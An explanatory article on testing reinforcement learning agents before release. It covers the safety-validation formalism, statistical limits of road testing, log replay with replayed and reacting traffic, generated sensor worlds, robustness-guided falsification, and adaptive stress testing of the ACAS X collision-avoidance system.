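# Testing Reinforcement Learning Agents Before Release by Replay and Counterfactual Simulation

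## What these tests are and why they come before release

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the software towards actions that led to higher rewards. The result is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents drive cars, recommend medical treatment or work on live computer systems, where a bad action can injure someone or destroy data. Before releasing an agent, developers can test how it acts in dangerous situations rebuilt from recordings or invented in a simulator, where its mistakes harm nobody.

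### A car approaches a crossing

An automated car is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 43 kilometres per hour, towards a pedestrian crossing. Many times a second, its software processes camera and radar readings and issues a command to steer, brake or accelerate. The rule that maps each situation to an action, usually a neural network, is the agent's policy. A pedestrian steps off the kerb when the car is 20 metres away. If the policy brakes at 6 metres per second squared as soon as the sensors register the pedestrian, the car stops in 12 metres. If low sun delays detection by half a second, the car travels 6 metres before braking and stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian. If the delay is one second, the car travels 12 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 25 kilometres per hour.

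In testing, a scenario is the starting situation together with the behaviour of everything the agent does not control, here the road, the light and the pedestrian. A disturbance is anything in the scenario that the tester may vary, such as the detection delay. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and outcomes in one run. "No collision" is a safety property, and a trajectory that breaks it is a failure. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, tested a driving policy in a similar crosswalk scenario, though that policy followed written rules rather than using a trained network.

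### The formal picture

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a compact notation for such tests. There is a system (the car and its policy), an environment (the street) and a safety property, written ψ. The tester chooses disturbances x, in general a whole sequence with a value for every time step. Each x has a probability density p(x), which comes from data or from expert judgement and describes how likely those disturbances are in the real environment. With the system and the environment fixed, the simulator turns disturbances into a trajectory:

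s = f(x)

The trajectory s either satisfies the requirement ψ or does not. ψ has to be exact so that a computer can check it at every step. In aviation, for example, ψ can require that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment.

Corso and colleagues define three tasks using this setup. Falsification means finding any x for which f(x) breaks ψ. In the crossing example, the car has 8 metres to spare at 12 metres per second, so any delay longer than two-thirds of a second breaks ψ. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing x with the highest p(x). If long delays are rarer than short ones, that is a delay just past two-thirds of a second. Estimating the failure probability means computing how often f(x) breaks ψ when x follows p(x), which here is the share of such crossings on which the delay exceeds two-thirds of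 a second. Falsification needs no probabilities. The other two results are only as accurate as p(x), and a tester who misjudges how often low sun blinds a camera will get the failure rate wrong by the same factor.

The formula also implicitly assumes that x contains every random event in the run, including any random draws the policy makes, since otherwise s would not follow from x alone. Testers often cannot set all of these events. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates the starting conditions, which the tester picks, from the remaining randomness, which the tester neither sees nor controls. Each starting condition then has a probability of failure instead of a plain yes or no.

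Engineers can prove some properties of small neural networks by analysing the weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters too large for those techniques. Testers instead treat such a network as a black box, feeding in disturbances and observing the resulting trajectory. This can reveal failures, but it can practically never prove that there are none. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a later textbook on the subject co-written by three of the survey's authors, covers applications from vehicles and aviation to finance and healthcare.

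### Why average reward says little about disasters

The average reward, which training already produces, can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for each crossing it passes and loses 1,000 for a collision. A policy that never collides averages 1 point per crossing, while one that collides once in a million crossings averages 0.999. Small differences in travel time would hide that gap.

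"Safe" reinforcement learning algorithms add a second number, a cost for undesirable behaviour, and try to keep its average below a budget. But an average can hide rare, serious failures. A policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten averages 10, well inside a budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this effect in five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. On one task, policies from an algorithm called CPO had an average cost of 19 against that budget of 25, while their worst tenth of runs averaged 139. They also earned about a ninth of the reward of the best policies, so the low average did not come from doing the job carefully. *SteinGate* (2026), a proposed training method, targets the same flaw. Fatal crashes are much rarer than one run in ten, and the rarer a disaster is, the less it affects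 the average.

### Why live testing cannot fill the gap

The obvious remedy is to release nothing until the agent has worked for a long time, under supervision, without a disaster. How long is long enough? Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs with no failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean runs can ask how large p could be before such a record becomes implausible, and by convention draws the line at 5%:

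(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in trials. If none of 1,500 patients suffers a given reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

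In a study by Uesato and colleagues, a simulated humanoid that earned reward for staying on its feet fell about once in 110,000 runs. Under this rule, a tester would need about 330,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more than the 300,000 runs used to train it. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36.

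Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The table adds their figures for more common events and for harder questions, with the time the same hundred cars would take.

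| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after a drive with no such event | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
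| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Road testing can therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary crashes within months, but it can't realistically do so for deaths before release. Even the figure of 275 million miles is optimistic, because it assumes that no deaths occur. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would still have only about a 22% chance of none. The required distance also grows as the human death rate falls. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reported an official estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles.

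The rule also requires more than driving enough miles. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, uses the same formula to determine when testers may stop driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives two warnings about it. The route must cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, because 275 million miles of dry motorway would prove little about crossings at dusk. Testers also may not extend the drive after a failure, because continuing until the results look good raises the chance of passing an unsafe car.

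Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has accumulated distances on this scale. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's published total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. But those miles were driven on public roads with no human driver, so they came after the release decision that the evidence was supposed to inform. The software also changed over those miles, and miles driven under an old policy are evidence about a new one only if someone can argue that the two behave alike.

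The other objection to live testing is that it is dangerous, since observing a collision on the road means letting it happen. Test drivers intervene to prevent collisions, so the developer must then simulate what the car would have done without them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods alongside test driving, including simulation. Simulated runs are easy to repeat, so n can be very large. The rule of three then bounds the failure rate in the simulator, but that bound applies on the road only to the extent that simulated outcomes match real ones, which is called simulator fidelity.

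### What "it passed in simulation" can mean

A developer who reports that an agent passed in simulation may have any of three findings in mind.

The report may describe what the policy does in one situation. For example, the tester sets the delay to half a second, runs the candidate policy (the new policy being considered for release) and sees the car brake. This finding is definite but narrow, because the same policy kills someone when the delay is one second.

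A test's finding can also cover a distribution of situations, p(x). The tester draws delays, walking speeds and road surfaces from this distribution, lets the candidate policy drive through each combination, and counts the collisions. This requires a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change the situations it meets next.

A counterfactual may also concern a single recorded case. Suppose a car under the old policy hit a pedestrian, and the recording shows a detection delay of 0.8 seconds. The car needed 21.6 metres to stop but had only 20. Under a candidate policy that brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of 6, it would have needed 18.6 metres and stopped in time. The comparison keeps everything else the same, including the glare and the moment the pedestrian stepped out. Recordings seldom contain all these details, so testers infer the missing ones with structural causal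 models, which are equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and unobserved noise.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels that match these findings fairly well. Association, written P(y | x), concerns which things occur together, such as which action the policy produces in a given situation. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what follows when somebody changes something, such as how often collisions follow if the candidate policy takes control. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known.

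Evidence at one level generally does not answer questions at the next. Driving records may show that hard braking is associated with collisions because people brake hard when they are in danger, but it doesn't follow that a policy that brakes less will crash less. An experiment over thousands of crossings can establish the collision rate under each policy without showing whether the new one would have avoided hitting a particular pedestrian. The tests match the levels least closely at association, because a tester who sets up a situation in a simulator is already intervening. This makes little difference for a trained policy, because its action depends only on its inputs, so observing it in a situation and placing it there give the same answer. The answers can differ for human drivers, who react to things that no sensor recorded.

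### Language model agents

The same questions arise for agents built on language models, because these models are now partly trained with reinforcement learning. Developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. They also reward reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for results that a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the failures of both kinds of training alongside hidden simulator bugs and overfitting to a single scenario.

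The notation carries over with little change. The state is the conversation and the files so far, and an action is a message or a tool call, such as a command to a server. The disturbances x are the user's messages and whatever the tools return, the trajectory s is the transcript, and ψ might be "deletes no file outside the project folder". Some of the statistical methods carry over too. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes the use of importance sampling in both fields. Testers oversample the inputs likely to cause failures, then reweight the results to estimate the true failure rate. The hard part is estimating p(x), because there is no measurement of what users may ask of an agent comparable to an engineer's measurement of how fast people walk across a road.

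### The usual order of work

Developers tend to start by putting the candidate policy in control of recorded real situations. They then search a simulator for failures that no recording contains. They do this before estimating failure rates because the efficient estimators require knowing roughly where the failures lie. Once they have the rates, they compare the candidate with the policy now in service. Where no trustworthy simulator exists, as in much of medicine, they make that comparison from data recorded under the logging policy, meaning whichever human or machine was in control at the time. They use counterfactual analysis to study individual accidents and near misses, and they check the simulator at every stage, since an error in it invalidates every result that depends on it. Release then starts small. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes the common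 practice for a new type of automated vehicle, in which the operator begins with a limited service and expands it step by step, as long as nothing unexpected casts doubt on the claimed dependability.

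## Replaying recorded situations with a new policy in control

A fleet that records its sensor data builds up a library of real situations. A natural first test of a candidate policy is log replay, which reruns these situations in simulation with the policy in control. For example, if a pedestrian stepped off a kerb in a recording, the simulated pedestrian does the same while the candidate policy drives the car.

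### From a recording to a score

Most driving is uneventful, so testers first pick out the risky moments: near misses, hard braking, alarms from the car's monitoring software, or crashes that engineers have reconstructed from physical evidence. To search a large archive automatically, they need a number for danger. Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before contact if nobody changes speed:

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂)

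Here d is the gap, v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ is the speed of whatever is in front of it. The formula applies only when the car behind is faster. Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact, provided the object in front keeps its speed:

a_req = (v₁ − v₂)² / 2d

When the car is approaching the crossing at 12 metres per second with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, TTC is 1.7 seconds and the required deceleration is 3.6 metres per second squared. After one second without braking, the gap is 8 metres and the required deceleration is 9 metres per second squared, more than the 6 this car applies. Required deceleration is useful because testers can compare it directly with what the brakes can do. TTC alone does not show how hard the car must brake. At 24 metres per second with the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, TTC is still 1.7 seconds, but the required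 deceleration doubles to 7.2 metres per second squared.

Neither measure detects tailgating. If two cars are 5 metres apart on a motorway and both are travelling at 30 metres per second, their closing speed is zero, and so is the required deceleration. Testers therefore also record the smallest gap, or the headway d / v₁, which is a sixth of a second here. Where paths cross, they use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving the area where the paths overlap and the other reaching it.

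Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, combines several such measures into one score for ranking scenarios:

S = β₁S_TTC + β₂S_dist + β₃S_lane + β₄S_jerk + β₅S_col

The terms stand for time to collision, smallest distance, departure from the lane, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and collision. Replay starts with the highest-scoring scenarios. Liu recommends setting the weights β from traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics. A tester who gives jerk a large weight will collect uncomfortable rides rather than dangerous ones.

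The next step is to rebuild the state. Wheel speeds, object detections and traffic-light phases arrive at different rates, so Liu's framework aligns their timestamps before each replay. At 12 metres per second, a timing error of 0.2 seconds would put the car 2.4 metres from its actual position.

The tester then gives the policy control of the car. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) does this with nine-second recordings from Waymo's public motion dataset. The first second sets every road user's starting position and speed. For the remaining eight seconds, the policy chooses an action every tenth of a second, the simulator uses equations of motion to compute the car's new position, and the policy observes the result. The simulator counts a collision when the outlines of two road users overlap, and it also checks whether the car left the road and how far it travelled along its route.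 Waymax gives the policy positions and speeds directly instead of simulating cameras, so it cannot test whether low sun delays detection.

### Comparing outputs with the record

The cheapest form of replay leaves out the handover. In an open-loop test, the policy receives each recorded observation oᵢ and outputs an action π(oᵢ), which the tester compares with the recorded driver's action aᵢ. The usual score is the mean squared error:

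E = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − π(oᵢ))²

The next observation comes from the recording whatever the policy did, so every input is real, but the policy never faces the results of its own mistakes. Suppose it points the car one degree to the left of the lane's direction. The error in any one frame is tiny, but if the policy does not correct it, a car travelling at 12 metres per second drifts 1.7 metres sideways in eight seconds, enough to leave its lane. Errors of the same size that alternate between left and right would do little harm.

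Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) showed in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that a model's error on recorded driving can be a poor guide to how well it drives. They trained 45 models to steer from camera images, scored each against recorded driving, and then let it drive in CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. Among the better-scoring half, the correlation between squared error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two models with similar errors, one crashed in every trial, usually by mistiming a turn, while the other completed most trips. The model with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons.

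The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers added side cameras and recordings of a car recovering from deliberate steering disturbances, because the models then had to respond to views away from the expert's path. The researchers also devised error measures that raised the correlation on ordinary recordings to about 0.65. But *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested those measures on 82 models in harder traffic, using a driving score that also counts infractions, and found correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56. The paper's own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69.

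On real recordings, the ranking of policies can even reverse. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced the first public benchmark that tests driving policies in closed loop on real-world data. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) used it to score policies from 0 to 100 in three ways: against the recording, in closed loop with replayed traffic, and in closed loop with cars that react.

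| What controls the car | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| PDM-Open, a small trained network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, a larger trained network | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| IDM, a car-following formula | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks one | 42 | 93 | 92 |

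PDM-Open receives only its own recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users, yet it predicted the human driver's path better than any other policy tested. When it was in control, it accumulated errors and could veer off the road. The formula might drive safely but lose most of its open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver.

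*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) found the same pattern on nuPlan. The reacting cars use nearly the same formula as the IDM policy, which may favour that policy, but this cannot explain the whole result because IDM scored almost as well among replayed cars, which do not use the formula.

### Replayed traffic and the false failure

Closed-loop replay lets errors accumulate, but it requires deciding how other road users should behave once the tested car departs from the recording. The simplest choice is to leave them on their recorded paths.

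Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 12 metres per second, with another car 10 metres behind it at the same speed. A pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of the first car. Its human driver reacts after one second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops 6 metres short of the pedestrian. The driver behind brakes equally hard half a second later and stops 4 metres behind the first car.

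The candidate policy brakes at once and stops 18 metres short of the pedestrian. The replayed car behind still begins to brake 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian appears, as it did in the recording. It hits the candidate's car at about 1.9 seconds, with a speed difference of 9 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour). The tester therefore records a collision against the safer policy, even though a driver who reacted to the earlier brake lights with the same half-second delay would again have stopped 4 metres behind.

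One remedy is to count only collisions for which the tested car is at fault, as nuPlan does. This can excuse a policy for braking early, but it may also excuse one that brakes hard for a shadow. More generally, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones because they never give way. Replayed conversations with language models have a similar flaw, since the recorded user cannot respond to the new model's answers.

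Replay can also produce a false pass. Suppose a recorded pedestrian jumped back because the old policy did not slow down. A candidate policy that slows slightly, then speeds up again, might have encouraged a real pedestrian to keep walking. The replayed pedestrian still jumps back, so the test shows no collision.

### Traffic that reacts and the false pass

To avoid false failures, testers can replace the recordings with simulated drivers. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the formula in the table above, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle in front:

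dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

The tester chooses the acceleration limit a, the target speed v₀, the exponent δ and the safety margin s*. On an empty road the car accelerates towards v₀. The last term varies with the inverse square of the gap, so the car brakes harder as the gap shrinks.

The formula includes no reaction time, which can hide reckless driving. Suppose a candidate policy pulls out of a side road and blocks the lane 15 metres in front of a car approaching at 12 metres per second. A simulated driver who responds within a tenth of a second can stop by braking at 5.2 metres per second squared, so the simulator records a pass. A person who takes one second to react has 3 metres left and, braking at 6 metres per second squared, hits the candidate's car at more than 10 metres per second.

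A policy trained among such drivers can learn to depend on them. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some policies among IDM cars and others among replayed cars, then tested each kind in both settings.

| Trained among | Collisions among replayed cars | Collisions among IDM cars |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed cars | 8.67% of runs | 4.91% |
| IDM cars | 25.15% | 6.50% |

The replayed cars surely caused some false failures, but both kinds of policy faced the same cars, so most of the difference between 8.67% and 25.15% must come from what the policies learned. Fu and colleagues think the policies trained among IDM cars had little incentive to avoid collisions, because the other cars stopped for them. A tester who looked only at the right-hand column would have missed most of that weakness.

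Reacting traffic can also make good driving look worse. In the nuPlan results, the same recorded human path scored 94 among replayed cars but 80 among reacting ones, probably because the simulated cars left their recorded positions while the human path stayed fixed. "Reacting traffic" also doesn't always mean that everyone reacts. IDM cars in Waymax adjust their speed but keep to the recorded path, so they can't swerve.

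Researchers have therefore tried to train simulated drivers that behave like people. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a recording and submit 32 simulated versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users. The organisers score how likely the real outcome was under the distribution of the entrant's simulations, using nine measurements such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. Higher likelihood gives a higher score, and collisions and road departures count double. In 2023, simulations in which road users kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and the winning entry scored 0.645. Submitting the real recording 32 times scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling.

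Recent scores are higher but probably use a different scale. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives 0.653 on the 2024 version of the challenge for SUMO, a traffic simulator built on old, fixed rules that is unlikely to be more realistic than the 2023 winner. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports 0.755 for a model trained on 52 days of human driving, and 0.725 for simulated drivers trained by playing against copies of themselves with a penalty that kept them close to human behaviour. The higher-scoring model collided more often, so a high realism score doesn't imply careful driving.

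A more serious problem for testers is that the challenge lets entrants control the automated car as well as the surrounding traffic. In a safety test, the candidate policy controls that car and may do something the traffic model did not predict. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) partly reproduced this condition by making the car follow its recorded path while the models controlled the rest of the traffic. Highly ranked models then failed in a significant number of scenarios that they had handled well when they controlled every vehicle.

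### Camera images from a path nobody drove

A policy that drives from cameras needs images from wherever it takes the car, but the recording contains only the views along the original path. NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark, avoids this problem by having the policy plan only once, using real camera images to choose a path for the next few seconds. The simulator then drives the whole path without showing the policy anything new, while other road users repeat their recorded motion. It scores the result on collisions and progress. The test can therefore penalise a dangerous plan even if it is close to the human driver's path, but it cannot show whether the policy would recover from a mistake.

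Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage, which became NAVSIM v2. Before testing any policy, they generated images from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that software can draw from a new viewpoint. The policy first plans four seconds from the real images, then plans another four from each of the generated views. If its first plan ended at position x̂ and view i starts at xᵢ, the weight of that view is

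wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores. Mistakes near where the policy was heading therefore count most.

Across 83 policies, this score explained about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best one-stage test. Computing it took an average of 13 decisions per scenario instead of 80. In March 2026, PDM-Closed led the public leaderboard with 56.6 out of 100, but it receives exact positions instead of images. DrivoR, the best entry without that advantage, scored 54.5. A car that kept a constant velocity scored 11.4.

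Poor image quality could also lower scores, so the researchers tested a policy trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on the original images and 61.0 on generated copies of the same views, but 44.2 on the displaced views. Most of the loss therefore came from being off the human's path.

Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict performance on real roads. Scores from two simulators can match more closely when the simulators share assumptions. When Aich and colleagues compared the original NAVSIM score with driving in CARLA, where traffic reacts and the physics are more complex, the correlation was lower than on nuPlan.

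### Generated worlds

Gaussian splatting works only near the recorded route, because the cameras did not capture what lay behind a parked lorry or down a side street. Generative world models fill in what is missing. They learn from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, then produce new sensor data step by step in response to the car's movements. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes such a model, developed by the British company Wayve. The model generates video for several camera views and lets the tester control the car's motion, other road users and the surroundings.

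*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates both camera images and lidar data (laser distance measurements). Engineers can take a recorded drive and send the car along a different route, add a road user or change the weather with a written instruction. For example, they can test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. The announcement includes many examples but no measurements of simulator fidelity.

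A generated street scene can look convincing but show a pedestrian moving at the wrong speed, so testers need evidence about driving outcomes as well as appearance. In December 2025, the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported Wayve's claim that test results from its next model, GAIA-3, closely match those from real driving.

NVIDIA published a more specific check of its 2026 model, OmniDreams. It ran four policies through 501 recorded scenes for 20 seconds each, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images reconstructed from the recordings. The policies ranked in the same order both times. This is useful evidence that the change of images did not distort the comparison. However, the traffic and physics were identical in both tests, so any errors in them would have affected both. Three of the four policies were the same model with four, two and one cameras, which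 should be fairly easy to rank.

More realistic images do not solve the problem of following cars that cannot react to the policy's driving. In a separate NVIDIA test on 574 scenes, a policy called Alpamayo 1.5 collided in 6.9% of runs, and rear collisions accounted for 5.3 percentage points of that. Following cars that cannot react would produce this pattern, so a tester should check how they were controlled before blaming the policy.

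### Situations missing from the logs

Replay starts from situations that the logging policy got into, however good the replay is. Aich and colleagues describe real driving datasets as almost entirely uneventful, and Montali and colleagues note that Waymo's public dataset contains few examples of the rarest and most dangerous behaviour. A larger archive would include more rare events, but it would still lack the situations that the logging policy systematically avoided.

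Suppose the old policy always slowed to 8 metres per second near schools, while the candidate drives at 12. If a replay begins when a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the candidate starts at 8 metres per second and needs to brake at only 1.6 metres per second squared. On the road, it would have been travelling at 12 metres per second and needed to brake at 3.6 metres per second squared. The replay tests how the candidate handles a situation the old policy created, but not whether the candidate would have created a worse one. Starting the replay earlier helps, though the scene then has more time to diverge from the recording. Reweighting logged data can correct for situations that are too rare in the logs, but not for ones that never occurred.

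Choosing risky moments introduces another bias, this time in the candidate's favour. Suppose the old and new policies each react late at 5% of crossings, at random and independently. A tester replays 1,000 cases in which the old policy reacted late. The candidate reacts in time in about 950 of them, so the developer can truthfully say that it fixes 95% of past near misses, although it is no safer than the old policy. The tester could discover this by also replaying ordinary crossings, because the candidate reacts late at 5% of those too. The bias is smaller when both policies fail for the same reason, such as low sun.

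Preparing the data can also remove dangerous cases. Cao and colleagues discarded recordings in which water droplets or lens flare badly affected the cameras, because they could not rebuild those scenes reliably. That makes sense for producing clear images, but it also removes some of the conditions in which a camera is most likely to miss a pedestrian.

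## Searching a simulator for situations in which the agent fails

To find dangers that no recording contains, testers let a search algorithm choose the disturbances in a simulator, run the policy, and use the result to choose more dangerous disturbances. In symbols, falsification is:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Most-likely failure analysis adds the probability of the disturbances:

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

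Here f(x) ∉ ψ means that the trajectory breaks the safety property. Random guessing rarely works, because x is a sequence of disturbances. If a pedestrian can do any of ten things each second, there are 10 billion possible ten-second walks, and perhaps only a few end in front of the car.

### Measuring how close a run came to failing

If a thousand runs all pass, a plain yes or no gives the search no clue about where to look next. Testers therefore often write the property in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Corso and colleagues write the rule against near mid-air collisions this way:

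ψ = □ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

The box □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The symbols d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft, in feet.

A computer can also turn this formula into a number called the robustness, ρ, which is positive when a run obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. At any moment the aircraft are safe if they are at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically, so the margin at that moment is the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100. The rule must hold throughout, so the robustness is the smallest margin in the run:

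ρ = min over t of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100)

Suppose two aircraft are 600 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically at the worst moment. The robustness is 100 and the run passes. If an earlier turn brings them to 520 feet horizontally, the robustness falls to 20, so the search tries turning even earlier. If that brings them to 480 feet, the robustness is −20 and the search has found a failure.

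The robustness can also stay the same when the search moves closer to a failure. When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the robustness is 2,500 whether they are at the same altitude or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Rescaling the two distances helps, but Corso and colleagues point out that this requires knowing their ranges in advance. The minimum and maximum also make the robustness change abruptly as the disturbances change. According to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), falsification tools widely use search methods that need no derivatives because of these abrupt changes and the complexity of the simulators.

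The run with the lowest robustness is rarely the most likely failure. In the crossing example, minimising the car's margin pushes the detection delay to the longest value the tester allows, while the most likely failure has a delay just over two-thirds of a second.

### Training an adversary

Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures by using reinforcement learning on the tester's side. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a second agent, the adversary, that controls the disturbances. At each time step it observes the simulator's state s and chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next stride. The system under test responds as it normally would, and the simulator computes the next state. The run ends when a failure occurs or time runs out. The adversary's reward is:

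- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is how far it was from failing
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is how likely that disturbance is in that state

Because each reward is the logarithm of a step's probability, an adversary that maximises the total reward also maximises the product of those probabilities, which is the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose a collision can follow either from five small hesitations by a pedestrian, each with probability 0.3, or from four ordinary steps, each with probability 0.9, and one wild leap with probability 0.001. The hesitations earn a total of −6.0 and the sequence with the leap earns −7.3, so the adversary learns to make the pedestrian hesitate.

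The bonus must be large enough that any failure scores higher than a likely but harmless run. It is the same for a scrape as for a fatal crash, so a tester who cares mainly about deaths has to write that into the definition of failure.

Lee and colleagues trained their adversary with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far. On each pass, the algorithm starts at the root and, at each branching point, picks the disturbance with the highest value of

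Q + c√(ln N / n)

Q is the average total reward that followed this disturbance, N is the number of visits to the branching point, and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried this disturbance there. The second term favours rarely tried disturbances, and c sets how strongly. When the algorithm reaches a new point, it finishes the run with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update Q along the path. The algorithm also limits how quickly it adds branches, because otherwise it would never try the same disturbance twice. With the settings in this study, a point visited 100 times could have about 25 branches.

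Tree search works even if the simulator's state can't be read. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the aircraft system in this study as a compiled program whose memory the researchers could not read. The adversary therefore chose the seeds that determine a random number generator's output. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same run, so the algorithm can return to any branch.

The other common solver is deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives an example in which a car approaches a crossing at 11.2 metres per second from 35 metres away. The adversary controls the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. It receives a penalty for each disturbance, based on how far the disturbance is from the average relative to the normal variation.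 If the run ends without a collision, it receives a much larger penalty that grows with the distance between the pedestrian and the car, so early in training it learns to bring the two together.

A network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, but a tree of seeds can't, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. However, Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can need many simulations and that its training is sometimes fragile. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out the same adaptive stress testing scheme for systems at sea.

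### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

The aircraft system was ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. In 2018, the aviation standards body RTCA accepted it as the successor to an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes on 100 two-aircraft encounters drawn from a statistical model of American radar data, choosing starting positions likely to lead to trouble. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

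After 2,000 simulated runs per encounter, the search had found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The 18% measures how often the search succeeded and is not a direct estimate of how often ACAS X fails. In a separate study of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later prototype had near mid-air collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

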